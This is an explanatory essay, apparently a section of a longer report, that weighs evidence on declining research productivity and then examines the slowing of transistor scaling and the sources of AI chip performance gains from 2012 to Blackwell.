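Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how fast research gets harder. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of scientists working on it. This ratio would stay constant if research weren't getting harder. They estimated the number of scientists by dividing research spending, including spending on equipment, by the average pay of highly educated workers.

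For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. This effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Narrower and broader definitions of research covering the whole industry give increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

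The table gives some of their other results. They estimated β assuming that λ is 1. The last column gives 2^β, the factor by which effort must rise each time the technology doubles to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β | Effort needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
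| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold | 3.4 | About 11 times |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold | 7.2 | About 150 times |
| Cotton yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold | −0.9 | About half |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold | – | – |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold | – | – |

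Medicine has no β because its output isn't a percentage. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted approvals by the American regulator and found that productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 before it partly recovered. For diseases, they divided the years of life saved by the number of publications. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. But the figure had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s, which shows that research on a problem can get easier before it gets harder.

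These results support Dettmers's rule if progress means percentage gains, since each doubling takes more effort than the last in almost every field. But the rule leaves out how much more, which determines whether anyone can afford to continue. For chip companies, each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. Their research became so much less productive because these increases compounded over more than twenty doublings, which the companies could pay for because demand for computing grew so fast.

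Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is an odd standard for calling research "harder". Moving from 32 million times the density of 1970 to 64 million times is a far bigger step than the first doubling, so needing 25 times as many people is hardly surprising. This is a fair point about chips. In absolute terms, the average chip researcher added over 100,000 times as much density in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues grant that it might be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder. But the objection fails for the economy as a whole, because any β above 1 means that absolute gains are also getting harder, and Jones puts β at about 3.

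The estimate for the whole economy is also the least reliable. It measures technology by the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines can't explain, and that part can shrink for reasons unrelated to ideas. Companies may also spend more of their research budgets defending their markets, which would look the same in the data as ideas getting scarcer.

### What scientists think of Nobel discoveries

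John Horgan, the science journalist who wrote *The End of Science*, points out in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?* that the economists mainly study applied science. Basic discoveries such as the neutron can't be measured in units like bushels per acre. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to get round this in The Atlantic in 2018 by asking scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields.

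Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of a physicist choosing between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how likely each decade's discoveries were to win such comparisons (Clancy). Physicists judged 1,370 pairs drawn from nine decades (Nanopolitan, 2018) and rated the later discoveries as less important (Schwichtenberg, *Is scientific progress slowing down*). Chemists and life scientists rated later discoveries about as highly as earlier ones, or slightly higher. Since the time and money spent on science had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was getting much less for its effort.

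Their results stop at the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes their explanation that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the prize. That count is too low, because by 2018 the physics committee had honoured at least five: the first Bose–Einstein condensates in gases (1995), neutrino masses, the accelerating universe, graphene (2004) and gravitational waves. Five is still few for almost three decades. Clancy also describes a growing delay between discovery and award. Before the 1970s about 90% of awards went to work from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 only about half did.

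UnHerd, which puts the number of physicists in the survey at 93, suggests that the prize committees may have become more cautious, or that there may be fewer discoveries worth honouring. Good work may also wait longer for a prize, since science has grown and the number of prizes hasn't. Comparing discoveries in pairs avoids the problem of this delay, but it favours old discoveries, whose consequences have had longer to appear and which every physicist learned as a student. The survey is decent evidence that no later decade in physics matched the 1920s, which few physicists dispute, but weak evidence of anything more.

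### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Citations provide a far larger sample. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that science and technology had become less "disruptive", on the basis of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that after a disruptive paper, people stop citing the work that came before it. Their CD index looks at what researchers cite in the five years after a paper appears:

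CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If these are 6, 4 and 10, the index is 2/20, or 0.1. It runs from −1 to 1. The average fell between 1945 and 2010.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues attributed the decline to references missing from the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 of these papers from the original charts, though not from the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed the top scorers, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents. They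 then checked a sample of the papers listed without references and found that 93% did have some. On their account, the average fell mostly because the databases' records of references became more complete.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They removed every paper without references from the critics' data and found that the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research, including obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the papers the critics had looked up, 48 were in the original study's database, which listed the references correctly for 45. This is a good answer to the charge that faulty records explain the whole decline, but it doesn't establish that the index measures what people mean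 by a breakthrough.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. The review is not an independent check, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors and it found the studies by searching for work that cites four articles on the index. One of the exceptions is a 2025 analysis of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, which found only noise after adjusting for other factors. Another 2025 study found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from almost 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the absolute number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This suggests that scientists still produce important work at a steady rate, but also much more minor work. That is still a fall in research productivity, because it takes many more scientists to produce the same amount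 of important work.

Some of the inventory's supporting evidence gives reason to doubt the method. Researchers have found declining disruptiveness in Japanese woodblock prints and Brazilian forró music, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that faulty citation records can't be causing the decline. But later works in any growing archive have more predecessors to resemble, which could lower such a measure regardless of what artists or scientists do. In the journals of the American Physical Society, disruptiveness has declined since the 1940s. Physicists built the Standard Model during the next three decades, so the index can fall even during some of the best years for fundamental physics.

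The dispute continued in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists, published in Science early that year. It found that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age, and that disruptive papers make up a smaller share of research in countries with older scientists. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, rejected the result because the study assumes the index is valid and ignores the many social reasons people cite papers. In September, Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, were still asking whether the 2023 finding is true, and called for more open research on such questions.

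### From physics to AI

Physics papers became less disruptive, but one study in the inventory found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014. Another found that AI patents became less disruptive over two decades. This evidence is slight, given the doubts about the disruption index, but it does not support the idea that AI research has aged as physics has.

Better chips don't appear to require new laws of nature, which limits how directly AI depends on progress in fundamental physics. Engineers design transistors with quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the 1920s and applied to solids soon afterwards. The top quark, the Higgs boson and the mass of the neutrino play no part in how a chip switches or how a model learns. Chip-makers do need new materials and better optics, but that is research within known laws. For example, physicists discovered giant magnetoresistance,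 which appears in the Nobel survey, in 1988. Ordinary quantum mechanics explains it, and it allowed manufacturers to fit far more data on a hard disk.

Hossenfelder thinks this inheritance will run out, and Backreaction's *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019) describes how. As experiments get more expensive, physicists do fewer and make fewer chance discoveries. Without discoveries, they don't get the new technology that would have made experiments cheaper, so costs rise further until nobody will pay. She calls the foundations of physics "the canary in the coal mine" and expects the same trouble wherever experiments become costly. Her examples are ecology and medicine, where small drug trials have found most of the easily seen effects.

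The main reply to her argument is that new physics can take decades to affect technology. The first transistor came about twenty years after quantum mechanics, and engineers are still improving transistors a century after the theory. Even if physicists had found supersymmetric particles as well as the Higgs boson in 2012, the discovery would be unlikely to affect the chips of the 2030s. It might never affect any, because a law whose effects appear only at a collider's energies is hard to use in a device that runs at room temperature. Her argument may hold over a century, but most forecasts of superintelligence cover a few years or decades.

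Her vicious circle could still arise in AI, since training the largest models is very expensive. But AI researchers can learn from small experiments in a way that particle physicists often can't. Physicists can't make a heavy particle in a collider too small to reach the required collision energy. AI researchers can train a small model, change one thing, train it again and fit a scaling law that predicts how a large model will do. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from a group that studies trends in AI, cites a 2023 study in which average scores on broad sets of tasks rose fairly predictably with scale. Still, some methods start to work only in large models, so small experiments can miss them.

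Physicists also can't know whether the LHC's successor will discover anything at higher energies, even if it works perfectly. AI developers at least know that human-level intelligence is physically possible, because people have it. Nothing comparable proves that intelligence far above the human level is possible. Dettmers argues that evolution has already taken human brains to a physical limit, since a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a larger one, and that computers are close to a similar limit. But data centres don't get their energy from digestion, so the biological limit doesn't help to answer the engineering question of whether chips are near a limit of their own.

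Some features of physics do apply to AI. Researchers find the easy ideas first, related ideas overlap, and progress depends on expensive machines that need continued funding. Congress canceled the Texas collider while it was still technically feasible, and investors could do the same to a large AI project. But as long as AI companies can sell what they build, investors have a reason to continue that Congress lacked.

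The closest parallel between physics and AI is that new ideas depend on equipment. Dettmers allows that better methods may come to matter more than scale, which would let AI progress even if chips stagnate. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that methods can improve independently of hardware. In image recognition, better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given score about every nine months. In several fields, including chess programs, methods had improved about as much as hardware. That makes sense if researchers find methods by running many experiments, or can use them only on faster machines, but it would be an odd coincidence if the methods came from thought alone. Epoch AI calls this link between methods and hardware speculative. If the link is real, a slowdown in computing would also slow the search for better methods, much as physicists who can't build a larger collider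 have fewer new results to theorize about.

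## How transistor scaling worked and where it has slowed

For decades, chips improved because engineers kept shrinking the transistors on them. Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, and used less power. Since then, manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors into each processor at close to the old rate, but density and energy use have improved more slowly, and the cost of a transistor may have stopped falling.

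### What Moore claimed

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) predicted how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to have a defect, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore said this number had been doubling every year and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in five years.

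According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964. His forecast still turned out to be good.

Moore had co-founded Intel by the time he returned to the subject. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three parts:

- Chips had become about 20 times larger.
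- Finer lines had made them about 32 times denser.
- Cleverer circuits and devices, which wasted less space between components, had contributed a factor of about 100.

Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines for several years. But the wasted space on chips was nearly gone, and he thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade. The usual statement of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, already uses this slower rate.

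### Dennard scaling

More transistors would have been of limited use if they had overheated the chip. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to avoid this. In the transistors they studied, a voltage on a "gate" controls whether current flows through a channel underneath, and a thin insulator separates the two. They proposed dividing the voltage and every length, including the insulator's thickness, by the same factor k.

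A transistor that switches on and off uses this much power:

P = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, which is the charge the transistor stores per volt. V is the voltage and f is how many times it switches per second. Shrinking by k changes each of these:

1. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
2. V falls by k, so V² falls by k².
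3. The current also falls by k. The time to switch is the stored charge divided by the current, or C × V / I, which falls by k. The transistor can therefore switch k times as often.
4. The new power is (C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f), which equals P/k².
5. The transistor's area has also fallen by k², so power per area is (P/k²) / (A/k²) = P/A, the same as before.

In a typical generation, k was about 1.4. Chips fit twice as many transistors in the same area and ran them 40% faster without using more power. The energy per switch, C × V², fell by a factor of k³, or about 2.7.

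Dennard and colleagues tested this with k = 5 by making transistors of both sizes. After they rescaled the measurements, the two sets of curves nearly matched, though the researchers attributed the exactness of one match to luck.

They also found two things that don't scale. A thinner wire has more resistance, so signals along a long wire get no faster when everything shrinks. This supports Dettmers's claim that moving data becomes the bottleneck as arithmetic gets more efficient. The other is leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off.

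### Why Dennard scaling ended

Leakage depends exponentially on the threshold, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt raises leakage tenfold or more, however small the transistor is. In 1974 leakage was too small to matter much outside memory chips. By the early 2000s, manufacturers had lowered the threshold so far that leakage through idle transistors wasted a large share of a chip's power. The insulator was also only about 1.2 nanometres (nm) thick, roughly five atoms, and electrons were leaking straight through it.

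The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold voltage, or the transistor switches slowly. The supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 volts by 2004, but only to about 0.7 volts in the two decades since. Rambus, a chip-technology company, explains that now that both voltages have nearly stopped falling, engineers can't hold power constant and still get the full gain in performance.

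If V stays fixed while everything else shrinks, power per transistor is (C/k) × V² × (k × f), the same as before. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so the heat from that area doubles each generation. Keeping the clock speed constant slows this growth, but power per area still rises by a factor of k, or 40%, each generation. With a fixed power budget, the share of the chip that can switch at once then falls to about 70% after one generation and to a quarter after four.

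Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". In 2011 Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues predicted that more than half of a chip would have to stay off by the 8 nm generation. Designers have reduced the problem by filling space with memory, which switches less often, and with circuits that each do one job efficiently. They have also found better insulators and used stronger cooling.

The slowdown is clearest in clock speeds. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in 2004, about 5,000 times as fast. If clock speeds had kept rising by 40% every two years, they would be about 150 GHz today. Tom's Hardware's *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14* lists top speeds of 4.8 to 5.1 GHz for processors on the newest manufacturing processes, and even the 6.2 GHz that an Intel desktop chip reached in 2024 is far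 below the old trend. From 2005, manufacturers put several processor cores on a chip instead, and by 2024 AMD was selling a server processor with 192. Extra cores only speed up work that software can divide among them, but most of the computation in AI models can be divided this way.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat would eventually have melted the chips. That seems right up to about 2004. But transistor counts have kept growing in the twenty years since, because designers stopped raising clock speeds and left parts of the chip idle.

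### Transistors per chip and per area

The table follows Intel processors up to 2000 and then Nvidia's largest GPUs. The densities for 2024 and 2026 are estimates.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 190 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 190,000 |
| Nvidia G80 | 2006 | 681 million | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia GK110 | 2012 | 7.1 billion | 13 million |
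| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 15.3 billion | 25 million |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 66 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 98 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 208 billion, on two chips | About 130 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion, on two chips | About 200 million |

From the first row to the last, the number of transistors per processor doubled every two years, as Moore's law predicts, though sustaining that pace took more and more researchers. But the last two processors each combine two chips in one package. The number of transistors per chip only about doubled between 2022 and 2026.

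Growth in transistor density has slowed more clearly. On Nvidia's GPUs, density doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2012 and has doubled about every three and a half years since. The 2006 to 2012 pace may be an unfair standard, because density on Intel's processors took about three years to double between 1971 and 2000. Manufacturers compensated during that earlier period by making chips larger. They can no longer do that, because a lithography machine, which prints the circuits with light, covers at most about 858 mm² in one exposure. Nvidia's largest chips are close to this "reticle limit".

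Manufacturers get round the reticle limit, the maximum size of a single chip, by joining several chips in one package. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says it now produces packages 5.5 times that size. It plans packages 14 times the limit for 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and 40 times the limit for 2029. The number of transistors per package could therefore keep doubling for some years even if transistor density stopped rising. But customers would have to pay for, power and cool the extra silicon.

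### What "2 nm" means

Manufacturers name each generation of their process, or "node", after a length. Until the 1990s, that length roughly matched a real dimension on the chip, such as the gate length or half the spacing between wires. Later generations improved density in other ways, and marketing departments kept shrinking the number as if every dimension had shrunk. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* describes the labels as names for generations of technology.

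The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast sponsored by the engineering society IEEE, gives physical dimensions for the named chip generations. Its "3 nm" generation has gates 16 nm long and 48 nm apart, and its "2 nm" generation has gates 14 nm long and 45 nm apart. It projects that gate length will stop shrinking at about 12 nm around 2028, after which further increases in density would have to come from stacking.

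If the names of chip generations were real lengths, going from 3 nm to 2 nm would make a chip 2.25 times as dense, but TSMC claimed 1.15 times for a typical chip. A forecaster who extrapolates from these names will badly overestimate progress.

### On-chip memory has barely shrunk

The figure for a whole chip also combines parts that have shrunk at different rates. Processors keep the data they need most in static random-access memory (SRAM), which usually uses six transistors per bit. Designers have made logic circuits denser partly by rearranging them, but the layout of the SRAM cell was already about as compact as possible. The cell's transistors also have to match closely, and random differences between them matter more as they get smaller.

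Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* reports that TSMC's SRAM became only 6% denser between its main 5 nm and 3 nm processes, and 11% denser between 3 nm and 2 nm. SRAM density therefore rose 18% in about five years, whereas it used to double with each generation. TSMC promises a further 28% increase with its next full generation, A14, in 2028. This would bring SRAM to about 48 million bits per mm², around 50% more than in 2020.

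Dettmers's argument about memory is strong. The main way around the problem is to stack memory on top of the processor. AMD has sold processors with stacked SRAM since 2022, and Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC plans to offer stacking with its A14 process from 2029. Stacking shortens the distance data travels, but it makes the memory cheaper only if the extra layer costs less than the space it saves.

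### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Moore's original prediction was about cost, which is the measure people disagree about most. Each new process fits more transistors on a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, but each wafer also costs more to make. The cost per transistor falls only if density grows faster than wafer cost.

The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2014 that the cost of a logic gate had fallen with every generation down to 28 nm, which entered production in 2011, and would then rise slightly. Milind Shah of Google presented estimates in 2023 in which the cost had stayed roughly flat since 28 nm. Intel, however, published charts until 2017 that showed its own cost per transistor still falling at 14 nm and 10 nm. The charts had no dollar figures, so outsiders couldn't check them.

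Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University found something in between in 2020. They estimated what a chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost to buy from a manufacturer such as TSMC:

| Process | Production began | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,433 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $453 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | $331 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $238 |

The price fell more than fivefold in the seven years before 28 nm, roughly halved in the seven years after, and then stopped falling. These figures are estimates from a model, because customers negotiate prices privately, but they suggest that the decline slowed at 28 nm and ended later.

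More recently, press reports have put the price of a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for 3 nm. If each 2 nm wafer holds 15% more transistors, each transistor would cost about 30% more. IT Home (2026) reports in *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* that wafer prices may rise by up to another 20% next year.

But prices depend on profit margins as well as production costs. According to Market Business News, TSMC kept 66.4% of its revenue after production costs in the third quarter of 2026, up from about half in the early 2010s. Part of what customers pay therefore reflects strong demand and weak competition. If Intel or Samsung became a serious rival, prices could fall without any advance in technology.

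### Energy per operation

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found that the number of computations computers could do per unit of energy doubled about every year and a half from the 1940s to 2009. He later found that the doubling time at full load had been closer to two and a half years since 2000. His figures cover whole computers, so they include gains from better design.

The gains from transistors alone have been smaller. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google compared the energy used by the same operations on a 45 nm process, from about 2008, and a 7 nm process from 2018. The energy needed to multiply two 32-bit numbers fell from 3.7 to 1.3 trillionths of a joule. This 2.8-fold improvement over ten years is about as much as Dennard scaling used to give in one generation. The energy needed to read from a small on-chip memory improved only 1.3-fold.

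TSMC expects to do better. Hardwareluxx reports that the company plans a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency for high-performance circuits between its N3P process, which entered production in 2024, and its A12 process, planned for 2029. That would double efficiency about every four years, though the 2.3-fold gain includes improvements in circuit design.

### What manufacturers plan

All three leading manufacturers now sell chips with gate-all-around transistors. Samsung introduced them in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025. In the previous design, the gate covered three sides of the channel. VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* explains that surrounding the channel on all four sides reduces leakage and gives the gate better control.

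The next change is to deliver power from the back of the chip. Power and signal wires used to share the front, and the power had to pass through many layers of thin metal. Moving the power wires to the back leaves more room for signals and wastes less voltage. Intel did this first, in its 18A process. United Daily News's *台積電法說四大焦點* (2026) says that Samsung plans to do it in 2027 and that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects demand for it in some AI chips but not in phones.

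These are the manufacturers' own claims about recent and planned processes. The "A" in TSMC's names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre.

| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | Late 2025 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15 times |
| TSMC A16 (power from the back) | Around the end of 2026 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10 times |
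| TSMC A14 | 2028 | N2P | +14% | −23% | 1.25 times |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | A14 | – | About −5% | 1.06 times |
| Intel 18A (power from the back) | 2025 | Intel 3 | +15% | – | 1.3 times |
| Intel 14A | 2028 | 18A | +15–20% | −25–35% | 1.3 times |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | Second 3 nm process | +5% | About −8% | 1.05 times |

A14 is TSMC's next full generation after N2, and DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* gives it a 1.2-fold density gain rather than 1.25-fold. At either rate, density would take roughly ten years to double. Nvidia's GPUs have improved much faster than that so far, but Rubin uses a 3 nm process, so it doesn't yet reflect these smaller gains.

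The planned dates are uncertain too. TSMC (2024) announced A16 for production in 2026. By April 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) had reported a delay to 2027. IT Home says TSMC now expects to start around the end of 2026, with the first chips about a year later. Samsung has postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* reports that Intel plans trial production of 14A in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028.

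Manufacturers also disagree about when to buy finer lithography. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light its optics collect. Standard extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nm light and have an NA of 0.33. High-NA machines raise the NA to 0.55 and can print features about 40% smaller, but they cost well over $300 million each. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* says Intel already uses one for parts of its Panther Lake processors. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) quotes Wei as saying TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. TSMC's choice suggests that cost now limits shrinking as much as optics does.

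After that, engineers hope to stack transistors. Logic circuits pair two types of transistor, which now sit side by side. Putting one on top of the other could save up to about half the area without shrinking either. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have built working examples in the laboratory, but none has announced a production date. The Belgian research centre imec expects production in the early 2030s.

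### Who says Moore's law is dead

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2022 that Moore's law was dead because chips no longer delivered twice the performance for the same money. He was answering complaints about Nvidia's new graphics card prices, so he had a reason to blame the technology. The same month, Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said the law was alive and predicted a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. He also had a commercial interest, because Intel needed orders for its factories. A year later he conceded that transistor counts now took closer to three years to double.

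The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson argued in 2018 that Moore's law no longer held. By their estimate, Intel's processors had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as the law predicted. Some of that gap was Intel's own fault, because its 10 nm process arrived years late while TSMC kept advancing its own processes. In 2019, TSMC defended the law by arguing that transistor density was still rising.

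Huang's measure matters most for an AI developer on a fixed budget, who gains little from a package with twice the silicon at twice the price. But Gelsinger's measure is still relevant to performance, because chips in the same package exchange data faster and with less energy than chips on separate circuit boards. This eases the bottleneck that Dettmers describes.

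## How AI chips kept improving, and whether they can go on

AI chips have improved very fast since 2012, even though transistors have improved slowly. By Nvidia's own count, its leading GPU performed about 4 trillion arithmetic operations a second in 2012 and 20,000 trillion in 2024. Only a small part of this 5,000-fold gain came from better transistors. Most of it came from redesigning the chip around the arithmetic neural networks need, and Nvidia can't repeat some of those changes.

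### Where the gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down the improvement in AI chips into factors that multiply together. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, covered the ten years up to the H100 chip. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the breakdown to Blackwell, the next generation.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
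|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times | About 13 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | 2 times |
| Two chips sold as one | – | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

Dally gave no figure for instructions in the later talk, so the 13 is what the other factors leave over.

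The instructions matter because a neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. In 2012 each multiplication and its addition needed their own instruction. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding the instruction and collecting its data took about 30 trillionths of a joule, while the arithmetic took 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia added units called Tensor Cores, which multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one instruction. That instruction performs 128 operations, so the arithmetic takes 110 trillionths of a joule, compared with 30 for the overhead. The energy per operation falls about 14-fold. On current GPUs the overhead is down to 11%, so removing the rest would save very little energy.

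Shorter number formats save even more. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits in each cuts the work to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. It also cuts off the rare extreme values, so that the 16 values cover the range where most numbers lie. According to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, converting the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4 changed its scores on three tests by at most two points, and one score went up. In a training test, 4-bit numbers made the work 1.9 times as fast. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that AI developers can use much of the gain from 4-bit numbers.

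The factor for skipping zeros is less solid. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two numbers in every four if both are zero, which in theory doubles the speed. But developers have to force the model into that pattern and then retrain it to recover the lost accuracy. The final factor of two came with Blackwell, where Dally said Nvidia "kind of cheated" because what it calls one GPU is two chips of the maximum size.

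Dally's list covers only peak arithmetic speed, so it leaves out two improvements that help a chip reach that peak. One is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that when Nvidia adopted HBM in 2016, the best memory speed in its datacentre GPUs rose from 333 to 732 billion bytes a second. The other is faster links between GPUs, which matter because the largest models don't fit on one GPU. An H100 exchanges 900 billion bytes a second with the other GPUs in its server, of which there are usually seven. A Blackwell GPU exchanges twice as much, and Nvidia connects 72 of them in one cabinet.

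### What remains of a sevenfold gain

Nvidia advertises that Blackwell Ultra, its 2025 generation, multiplies matrices seven times as fast as the H100's generation. The chips' specifications give the same ratio, but for different number formats. Dally's slides list 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, while Del Sozzo and colleagues list 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the B300, the main Blackwell Ultra chip. The B300 also has twice as much silicon and uses 1,100 watts instead of 700.

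| Comparison | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised: 8 bits against 4 bits | 2,000 trillion/s | 14,000 trillion/s | 7 times |
| Both at 8 bits | 2,000 trillion/s | 4,500 trillion/s | 2.25 times |
| 8 bits, for one full-size piece of silicon | 2,000 trillion/s | 2,250 trillion/s | 1.13 times |
| 8 bits, per watt | 2.9 trillion/s | 4.1 trillion/s | 1.43 times |

Half of a B300 would use about 550 watts, so with the same format and area it would do 13% more work than an H100 on about a fifth less power. Engineers could use the spare power to raise its clock speed, but power rises faster than speed, so the total gain over the H100 would stay below 43%. With format, area and power fixed, the sevenfold gain shrinks to between 1.1 and 1.4 times. This is a harsh test because both chips use versions of the same manufacturing process, but little of the advertised gain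 came from a better transistor or a generally better design.

Nvidia also freed up chip space by cutting back on hardware for other kinds of arithmetic. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, and the speed of Nvidia's chips at it peaked with the H100 and has fallen since. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has already taken most of that space, so it can't gain much more this way.

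### Huang's law

Nvidia's supporters call its rate of progress Huang's law, after Jensen Huang. In 2024 Huang presented a version that compares the P100 chip from 2016, which did 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with a Blackwell chip, which does 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second when skipping zeros. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or about 138% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this law is based on five chips and mixes number formats, which inflates the result. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four and skipping zeros for a factor of two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year.

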